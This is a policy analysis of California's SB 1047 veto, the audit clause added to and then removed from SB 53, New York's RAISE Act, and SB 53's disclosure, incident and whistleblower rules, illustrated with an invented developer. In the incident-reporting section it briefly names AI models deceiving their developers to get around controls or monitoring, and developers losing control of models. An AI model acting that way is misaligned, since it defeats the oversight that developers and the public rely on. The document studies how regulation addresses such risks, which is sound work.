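Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, were among the researchers who backed SB 1047. In a letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They wrote that it had no licensing regime and did not make developers liable for catastrophes that were not their fault. They compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which became safe through deliberate effort by industry and government,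 and cited Boeing as a warning of what happens when regulators let a company supervise itself. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, as critics charged, companies should have no trouble accepting responsibility for preventing them.

Some staff at Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting the bill, against their employers' position, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's opposition in a separate letter. The Assembly committee staff's June analysis had opened with an earlier open letter, in which current and former employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". That letter was not about SB 1047, but the incentives it describes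 are a good reason to want an outside auditor.

Supporters rarely gave that reason themselves. Bengio and colleagues described the bill as relying on "company self-assessments of risk", though its text already required an annual third-party audit. They may have left the audit out to show how light the bill was. They put more weight on whistleblower protections, which opponents disputed least. Lofgren supported these protections, and Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their lengthy letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI* (2024).

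### Newsom's veto message

At a symposium in Berkeley earlier that year, Newsom had warned of trouble "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase a shiny object". CalChamber quoted this remark when it asked him to veto the bill. His veto message of 29 September began with the AI industry's importance to California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. CalChamber had made nearly the same argument three weeks earlier. This is an odd reason for a veto, because it supports a wider law, and leaving the largest models without rules does nothing about the small ones. It works better as a warning that any fixed threshold will become outdated,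 but the bill allowed GovOps to revise the definition of a covered model, a power that NetChoice had complained about.

Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. These criteria make sense for a program that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but they fit SB 1047's targets less well. A general-purpose model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails, so a developer can't manage the risk by looking only at ordinary uses.

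His third complaint was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it seems to mean that the state should study how fast AI's abilities and dangers are growing before it sets developers' duties. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he announced in a separate statement that he was working on such an analysis with Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, and others. This effort became the Working Group.

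The veto message's emphasis on evidence resembles Lofgren's. In her August letter, she had written of the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same words appear in the veto message's passage about federal guidance. This suggests that Newsom's staff had read her letter closely, though it doesn't prove that she persuaded him. Lofgren praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and again called for rules based on empirical data.

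In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the Governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend it. Asking for evidence first is also difficult because developers hold much of the relevant evidence, some of which SB 1047's test records and audit reports would have made public.

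In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and the consequences for bad actors had to be clear and enforceable. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and thought that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He therefore rejected OpenAI's main argument, although he vetoed the bill as OpenAI wanted.

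### Did audits play any part?

Newsom didn't mention audits, but that doesn't settle whether they were a reason for the veto. He also didn't mention liability, open models or the shutdown duty, which opponents had raised all summer and which may well have influenced him. A California governor also has to accept or reject a policy bill as a whole, so the veto doesn't show what he thought of each provision.

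The letters opposing the bill are better evidence that the audit was probably not a main reason for the veto. OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and Lofgren did not mention the audit in their letters, and neither did CalChamber when it requested a veto. If the audit had been a main reason, at least some of the people asking for a veto would probably have complained about it.

The audit requirement could still have contributed indirectly to the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and also covers models regardless of how customers use them, so his objections to SB 1047's scope can't have been decisive on their own. By then he had the Working Group's report, which met his demand for evidence, and a bill with much lighter duties. If SB 1047's overall burden troubled him more than he said in his veto message, the annual audit was part of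 that burden. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry", but she offered no evidence that any particular clause was responsible.

Newsom's approval of safety protocols is not an endorsement of audits either, since a state can require a company to adopt a plan without having anyone check that the company follows it. The Assembly's privacy committee evidently thought he had left open whether to require audits. In July 2025, its staff quoted his paragraph on safety protocols at length in the same analysis where they proposed adding annual third-party audits to SB 53.

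## Why was an audit clause added to SB 53 and then removed?

The Assembly's privacy committee added an audit clause to SB 53 in July 2025 because its staff thought the public should not have to rely on developers' own claims of compliance. Lawmakers removed it about six weeks later. Committee staff attributed this and other cuts to "opposition concerns", but neither they nor Wiener nor the bill's sponsors named anyone who had objected to the audit. Most likely, Wiener gave it up to soften industry opposition and improve the chances that Newsom would sign.

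### The Working Group's case for outside assessment

Newsom's Working Group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, but the group's principles were close to those of the vetoed bill, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted. The main difference was legal liability, which the report hardly discussed, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

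The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers should disclose how they manage risks, and outsiders should be able to check those disclosures. The privacy committee's July analysis quotes the group's historical example for each part. The example for disclosure was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know more than anyone else about the risks of their products, so the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to see their internal assessments. The example for verification was the energy industry, whose own simulations had predicted lasting harm. The group thought independent assessment of such evidence could have helped governments make better decisions.

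The group argued that disclosure has a limit because developers can't disclose what they don't know. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" for three reasons. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds, so they notice different problems. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The report also proposed safe harbors, which would legally protect outsiders who test a model in good faith.

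This is a good argument for letting many independent researchers test models, but a weaker one for a compliance audit by a firm that the developer hires. The group classed a developer's contractors as "second-party" evaluators, and a hired auditor has the kind of contractual tie that the group wanted to avoid.

The group favoured "third-party verification mechanisms", which companies could use to show that they followed good practice, but it did not say that the law should require them. It also endorsed no particular bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* acknowledged. People who commented on the group's March draft had warned that outside evaluators lacked agreed standards and often could not get access to the models. The committee's staff later described their audit clause as implementing the group's recommendations, which was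 a generous reading because the clause made audits mandatory.

### How the clause entered the bill

Until July, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener then expanded it to require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, and to report serious incidents to the Attorney General. He said this would turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. MultiState reported that one of his social media posts about the changes ended with "No liability".

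Outside assessment stayed optional in this version. A developer had to say whether and how it used third parties. If it had hired any, it had to publish their results, say how much access they had received before release, and disclose any limits on what they could tell the public or the government. The bill's preamble took several principles from the Working Group almost word for word, but it left third-party evaluations out of the group's list of key tools for transparency, which also included whistleblower protections and public disclosure.

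The sponsors did not ask for an audit either, at least in the letter reprinted in the committee's July analysis. They listed four Working Group recommendations that the bill would carry out, none of which was for outside audits, and described the result as "low-burden".

The proposal instead appeared in the committee's own amendments, which Wiener accepted. Staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams and claimed that earlier independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. The climate claim went well beyond what the Working Group had written, and it doesn't fit the clause staff proposed. An auditor checking whether an oil company followed its own environmental plan would not necessarily have read its climate research, let alone told the public about it.

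Staff accepted that the "nascent industry" of AI auditors could not yet meet the demand, and noted that critics had said the same about other California bills on AI auditing. Their answer was to delay the first audits until 2030. They argued that government should help useful markets develop when ordinary economic forces don't create them. This argument has some merit, because a firm has little reason to train AI auditors if nobody has to hire them, and a fixed date would have given firms a reason to start. However, the clause did not assign anyone to write audit standards or accredit auditors during the four years before audits began.

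The committee approved the bill with the audit clause on 16 July, without a vote against.

### What the clause required

The audit clause would have required every large developer, at least once a year from 1 January 2030, to "retain an independent third-party auditor to produce a report". The report had to assess whether the developer had "substantially complied with its safety and security protocol", describe any substantial failures in the past year, and identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear for the auditor to tell whether the developer had followed it.

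The auditor would have had access to everything the developer produced to comply with the law, and to any other materials reasonably necessary for the assessment. SB 1047's audit differed in almost every other respect:

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2030 |
| Developers covered | Any developer of a covered model | Those past the 10^26-operation threshold with more than $100 million in annual revenue |
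| What the auditor checked | The bill's main safety duties, including reasonable care | Whether the developer had followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear |
| Required expertise | None specified | At least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models |
| State rules for audits | Regulations from GovOps | None |
| Results | The developer published a redacted report; the Attorney General could request the full one | The auditor sent the Attorney General a high-level summary |
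| Maximum penalty for an auditor | Apparently $50,000, then $100,000 for later violations | $10,000 |

Brackwater, the invented developer, tested its model for biological risks five weeks after its engineers began using it. Under the SB 53 clause, an auditor would still have reported the late test, because it broke the company's own protocol. But the auditor would not have had to report that Brackwater published a revised protocol late, because that deadline came from the law. The public would not have learned that Brackwater had failed its audit, because the Attorney General would have published only anonymised, combined information about the audits, and the summaries would have been exempt from the public records law.

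The narrower clause dealt with the most serious objections to SB 1047's audit. Anthropic had feared that a state agency could shape safety plans by telling auditors how to interpret "reasonable care". The new auditor would not have applied that standard, and no agency would have written rules for the audit. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that auditors had no agreed standards to work from. Under the new clause, the auditor would have used each developer's own protocol as the standard. This meant a developer could have made its audit easier by promising less. The auditor would have had to report a vague promise, but could have passed a clear one that was easy to meet.

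The penalties for ignoring the clause were also light. A developer that knowingly broke the law without creating a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would have owed at most $100,000 per violation, or 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the $100 million minimum. A company could have chosen to pay the fine instead of getting the audit, although the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit might have outweighed the fine.

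### When and how lawmakers removed it

Some of the cuts listed in the committee's September analysis date from floor amendments of 5 September, but lawmakers probably removed the audit clause a week earlier, on 29 August. Transformer reported, in an article online by 5 September, that lawmakers had dropped the audits "last week" and had amended the bill "last Friday". FastDemocracy's record of the bill shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 53 with amendments on 29 August. The amended text followed on 2 September.

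The Appropriations Committee considers what bills will cost the state. On 29 August its chair, Buffy Wicks, read out brief results for 261 Senate bills, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). She blamed the state's budget for some hard choices. Cost is an unlikely reason for removing the audit, though, because developers would have paid the auditors and the Attorney General would have received only a few summaries a year, starting in 2030. A Senate floor analysis from September put the Department of Justice's costs under the bill at about $2 million a year, for work such as reviewing incident reports and enforcing the law.

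When SB 53 returned to the privacy committee on 11 September, neither Wiener nor Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, mentioned the audit. Wiener told members that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" since July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He went through the main changes, including the higher revenue threshold, the simpler disclosures and the $1 million limit on penalties. Billen said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders over "good faith concerns about large developers".

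No one else in the room did either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had written the audit clause, thanked Wiener for his persistence and praised the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

The bill lost other outside checks that summer besides the audit. The July version would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside evaluators from reporting dangers or violations to the Attorney General. By September, the whistleblower protections covered only employees, and committee staff pointed out that this left auditors and red-teamers (people who look for a model's weaknesses by attacking it) unprotected. The September version also replaced detailed disclosures about outside evaluators with a summary of how far the developer had involved them. The July bill had no safe harbor like the one the Working Group proposed, but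 its provisions on outside evaluators came closest to one.

### What companies and trade groups said

Transformer reported that tech companies and their trade associations were raising their complaints about SB 53 more in Wiener's office than in public. They objected to needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode said some of them were "just never going to be happy".

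The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups set out their position in a letter to the committee in July, before the audit clause existed. They wanted the bill to focus on risky models instead of large companies. They also thought its disclosures were far too specific and compared them to a bank publishing the location of its security cameras. The July analysis also includes a letter in which the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, criticised SB 53 for using a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the bill did not contain.

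The Chamber of Commerce wrote its letter before lawmakers added the audit clause, so it could not have asked them to remove it. It did ask them to replace the new transparency reports with existing documents, which would need only a high-level summary of evaluations and of "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any". The words "if any" imply that outside assessment would remain voluntary. The final bill is very close to what the Chamber requested.

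The trade groups also got many of the other changes they had asked for. Lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and added an exception for false statements made in good faith. But they did not add the 60-day period the groups wanted for correcting violations, and they kept using revenue to decide which developers had the heaviest duties. In September, the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Their remaining complaints were about penalties, trade secrets and whistleblowers. They had no reason to raise audits because lawmakers had already removed that clause.

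OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote directly to Newsom on 11 August, asking him to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer quotes nothing in the letter about audits, but the request would have let OpenAI avoid them, along with the rest of the bill. SB 53's final text adopts a weaker form of the idea, letting OES accept compliance with a federal standard in place of a state requirement only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

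Anthropic supported the bill, though its published letter describes the version without the audit. The company wrote that SB 53 applied "trust but verify" through disclosure, and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It did not say whether it had wanted the audit removed. Transformer argued that the bill had become more "trust" than "verify", because without auditors the state would have to rely on incident reports and on insiders willing to speak up.

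Other large developers stayed out of the public debate. Diane Dixon, the privacy committee's Republican vice-chair, asked Wiener why the big platforms had taken no position, and he replied that he couldn't speak for them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York considered a similar bill that year, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In July 2025, when the RAISE Act had passed both houses and was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the California committee's staff called its third-party audits "arguably the most significant difference" from SB 53. They cited the New York bill's passage as a reason for California to consider audits too.

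The California staff had probably read an out-of-date draft of RAISE. Their analysis links to an earlier version, marked "amendment A", and says the bill protects whistleblowers and requires audits. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the two bills that autumn, while RAISE was awaiting Hochul's decision. It listed whistleblower protections as something SB 53 had and RAISE lacked. Its list of RAISE's stricter features included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but no audit requirement. New York's legislature seems to have dropped that requirement before passing the bill. The California staff repeated most of their comparison in September but left out the part about audits, even though SB 53 no longer required any. They may have noticed the mistake by then.

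Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with agreed amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It does not require an annual independent audit.

### Which explanation fits both states?

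The shortage of auditors was real, and it is the only practical objection to the audit that California's staff discussed in writing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described the standards for working with outside assessors as "nascent". But the committee had already allowed for the shortage by delaying the audits until 2030, and the Legislature could have postponed them again if there were still too few auditors by then. Critics might reasonably have answered that the state shouldn't require audits from a profession that doesn't exist yet, and that companies would meet a premature mandate with box-ticking. That would be a principled reason for removing the clause, but none of the participants gave it publicly. The shortage might explain why New York's legislators gave up on audits, but the California documents and the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison contain no evidence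 of those legislators' reasons.

There is better evidence that the companies' political influence played a part. The committee's staff said that lawmakers had narrowed the bill for its opponents, and several of the other cuts match the trade groups' written requests. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that tech lobbying had weakened the law. That August, Meta launched a political fund for California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, called Leading the Future. None of this proves that a company asked for the audit's removal. But the clause was an easy concession for Wiener, because neither he nor his sponsors had proposed it, and removing it left the plan he had announced on 9 July intact.

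It is less clear that Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 over the audit. He made no public statement about it, and although his administration took part in the negotiations, that does not show what it asked for. Still, Wiener had good reason to worry, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and an annual audit would have made SB 53 look more like it. Wiener probably needed the governor's signature more than extra votes. The privacy committee had passed the audit clause without opposition, and the final bill cleared the Assembly by 45 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to the September floor analysis and the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The Appropriations Committee was a more serious obstacle, since it could have held the bill back, as it did with dozens of others on 29 August.

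New York's experience suggests that fear of a veto may not fully explain why California removed its audit clause. A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill while deciding whether to sign it, and Hochul did so. Newsom had no such power, so Wiener had to settle any differences with him before the Legislature passed SB 53. New York's legislators had less need to remove their audit requirement to avoid a veto, because Hochul could have asked for its removal later, but they seem to have removed it anyway. That fits industry pressure or doubts about the supply of auditors better than a governor's refusal, though legislators may also have guessed what Hochul would accept.

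Industry pressure and fear of a veto probably reinforced each other. Companies could lobby Newsom as well as the Legislature, and their objections carried more weight with Wiener if the governor might share them.

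## What does SB 53 require in place of an audit?

In place of an audit, SB 53 relies mainly on developers' own disclosures. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish safety staff who report dangers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no one outside the company has to check whether it follows its framework.

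### Two tiers of developer

Under SB 53 as enacted, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties of a large developer apply only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a start-up that first passed that figure in 2026 would take on those duties in 2027.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
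|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one |
| Report at release | Publish basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Send OES summaries of risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to OES | No extra duty |
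| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Make none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff; tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, though Latham & Watkins' client alert *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes the penalties as applying to frontier developers in general. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without owing this penalty, but the Attorney General might find a remedy elsewhere in state law.

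SB 53 does not require developers to register with the state. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the law relies on regulators to identify the covered companies themselves. The best-known developers may be easy to identify, but a company that publishes neither its revenue nor the computing power it uses may be harder.

### The frontier AI framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The document has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

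- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
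- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around its oversight.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses its models and then to do what it described. Latham & Watkins tells clients that large developers must conduct risk assessments, but the statute imposes that duty indirectly, through this requirement. The law does not set a threshold, prescribe a test or say when a company must hold a model back.

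SB 53's wording became looser in the summer of 2025. According to successive digests on CalMatters' page for the bill, an earlier version required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", while the final version requires them to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's rule that an outsider must be able to tell whether the developer followed its plan.

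The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the change can be in effect for weeks before the public sees it.

### Reports on models and incidents

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must define in its framework when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, which gives it some control over how often it reports. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

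Companies also use their models internally, sometimes long before release. Large developers must send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell OES about. The word "any" seems to mean that a company with no new assessment doesn't have to send anything. OES must keep the summaries secure and limit which of its staff can see them. The law requires OES to review incident reports but does not mention reviewing these summaries.

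*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its account. This problem is worse for internal models because anyone can test a released model and publish what they find.

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
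- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The OES reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

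The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights need not be reported if nobody is hurt and no catastrophic risk materialises. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law.

OES can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of California's only for incident reporting, so a developer that used this option would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports under SB 53. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, welcomes the option as a bridge between state and federal oversight.

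### Whistleblowers

SB 53's own protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The second ground matters for enforcement because an employee can report a broken promise without judging how dangerous it was.

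An employee who suffers retaliation for a disclosure can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The court can award legal fees and order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed which employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. For example, an engineer who has no safety duties but sees a colleague delete a test result is not a covered employee. The engineer would still have some protection, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, including the right of other employees to report violations of SB 53.

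Disclosures made through a large developer's anonymous channel go to the company's own leadership, and the company doesn't have to tell the state about them. Every month, it must update the employee on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share disclosures with its officers and directors, except those accused in the disclosure.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. SB 53 does not give anyone a right to see that text, whereas the final version of SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety plan on request.

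The ban on materially false or misleading statements extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover an interview or a blog post. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

A large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) shows the same wording in the state's code.

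A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it, and a few weeks' delay to a major release could easily cost more. Latham & Watkins nonetheless calls the penalties steep. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations in one episode, since the law doesn't define a single violation.

### What remains of outside review

SB 53 mentions outside assessors in two places. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and the transparency report must summarise how far third-party evaluators took part. A company that uses none could comply with both requirements by saying so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the same interpretation and notes that Illinois has since required third-party review in its own law, SB 315.

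The law also sets no conditions for the evaluators a company uses. It doesn't define independence, require a minimum level of access or give evaluators the right to see the company's summary of their work before publication. A company could list a firm that spent two days with a model and one that spent two months with it as third-party evaluators, without explaining the difference.

The table below takes each function of SB 1047's annual audit and gives the nearest equivalent in SB 53.

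| Function of the SB 1047 audit | Nearest equivalent in SB 53 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sees unredacted records | The developer keeps redacted text for five years | Anyone with a right under the act to read it |
| An independent finding on compliance | None, unless the Attorney General sues and a court decides | A routine check by someone outside the company |
| A public report | The framework and the transparency reports | An author other than the developer |
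| A finding on internal controls | The framework describes internal governance; directors receive whistleblowers' disclosures | An assessment of whether the controls work |
| A regular cycle | The developer reviews its framework yearly and sends OES internal-use summaries, normally every three months | A regular check of past conduct |
| A lead auditor who certifies the result | The ban on false statements | A named person who vouches for compliance |

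SB 53's substitutes for the audit are strongest in what they require developers to publish. The public may well learn more about individual models from the law's transparency reports than it would have from a redacted annual audit, because the reports appear when a model is released and describe test results. However, the law has no substitute for an auditor's independent finding.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 "vague" on accountability, partly for this reason, and describes what the law provides as "disclosure of intentions". That description understates the law, because a large developer that fails to carry out its published intentions violates it. The stronger criticism is that the state has no regular way to detect such a failure. Although Singer and colleagues discuss government verification,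 the statute gives OES and the Attorney General no express power to inspect a developer, question its staff or test a model.

### Tracing a skipped test

Suppose Brackwater, the invented developer, now operates under SB 53 and had $800 million in revenue last year. Its framework again promises that biologists will test the final version of every model, this time before release. In May a competitor launches a strong model, and Brackwater's managers release their own without waiting for the biologists.

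Brackwater has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The state could learn of it in several ways.

On release day, Brackwater has to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. If the report leaves out biological risks, a careful reader could compare it with the framework and ask why. But Brackwater might write that it "assessed biological risks in line with our framework", relying on a test of an earlier version. Nobody could tell from that statement that the test was of an earlier version, though the statement might be a second violation.

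A biologist on Brackwater's safety staff could tell the Attorney General that the test never happened. This is probably the state's best chance of finding out, but it depends on someone being willing to risk a career over a model that may have hurt nobody. If the biologist uses the internal channel instead, Brackwater's directors will find out, but the Attorney General may not.

Reports to OES are unlikely to reveal a skipped test, because skipping a test is not a critical safety incident and the regular summaries cover only internal use. If the model later helped someone release a pathogen that killed 60 people, Brackwater would have to report the incident, but the form has no question about which tests the company ran. Investigators would probably discover the skipped test at that point.

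An outside evaluator might know that Brackwater never sent it the final version, but its contract could forbid it from saying so. A journalist could publish a leak. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

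In an investigation, the Attorney General could probably subpoena Brackwater's test logs under general state law, and could certainly seek them after filing a lawsuit. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to look at Brackwater, whereas an auditor would have asked for the logs routinely.

To win a penalty for the skipped test, the Attorney General would have to prove three things:

- Brackwater was a large frontier developer;
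- the framework that applied on the release date required this test for this model;
- Brackwater released the model without it.

The clause does not require proof of harm, danger or bad intent, though these would presumably affect the size of the penalty. Brackwater would probably contest the second point, perhaps by arguing that managers had changed the framework the day before release and still had 30 days to publish the change. It would then have to show when they made the decision and publish a justification for dropping a biological weapons test, which would be embarrassing. If the framework had promised testing only "where appropriate", Brackwater would have a much easier defence.

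A case over the sentence in the transparency report would be harder. The Attorney General would have to show that the sentence was materially false or misleading. Brackwater could answer that whoever wrote it relied in good faith on an internal record that wrongly marked the test as complete. That defence applies only to statements, so it would not excuse the skipped test.

If the court treated the test and the sentence as separate violations, Brackwater would owe at most $2 million, or 0.25% of its revenue. The penalty clause does not mention court orders, so the Attorney General would need another legal basis to make Brackwater run the test.

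### A company's promises and a common standard

SB 53 makes each large developer's own promises binding instead of holding all developers to one standard. Suppose Brackwater and a competitor each find that their new model triples a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory step. In its framework, Brackwater promised to hold back any model that more than doubled that chance, while the competitor promised to "consider appropriate mitigations". Both companies consider the matter and release their models. Brackwater has violated SB 53 and the competitor probably hasn't, although the danger is the same. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether the risk was unreasonable in both cases.

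The Attorney General can enforce every precise commitment in a framework, so the legally safest framework is short and vague. ARI argues that a company could even write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. That probably goes too far, since the law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General could argue that a statement of indifference is not one. But a framework that covered all ten subjects in little detail would be hard to challenge. ARI also correctly notes that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an update with a justification.

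The ban on false statements might also encourage silence. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the act, one reader argued that a company takes less legal risk by not discussing catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that the law requires large developers to discuss it in their frameworks and transparency reports. These companies therefore can't avoid the subject entirely, but their executives may still become more careful in interviews.

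AI companies' safety frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, when writing one was voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, concluded that this wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. SB 53 gives companies little reason to make their frameworks more specific.

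Defenders of the law can reply that publication exposes weak frameworks to comparison, as in the SaferAI study. Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for every company on every criterion. They calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. When one company has made a commitment, the others can't easily call it impractical. Customers, investors and prospective staff can read the results, and so can legislators deciding whether to require more.

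SB 53 strengthens this pressure in two ways. It requires large developers to publish a framework, even if they would rather publish nothing. Tran mentions xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing. The law also requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. This addresses another SaferAI finding, that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

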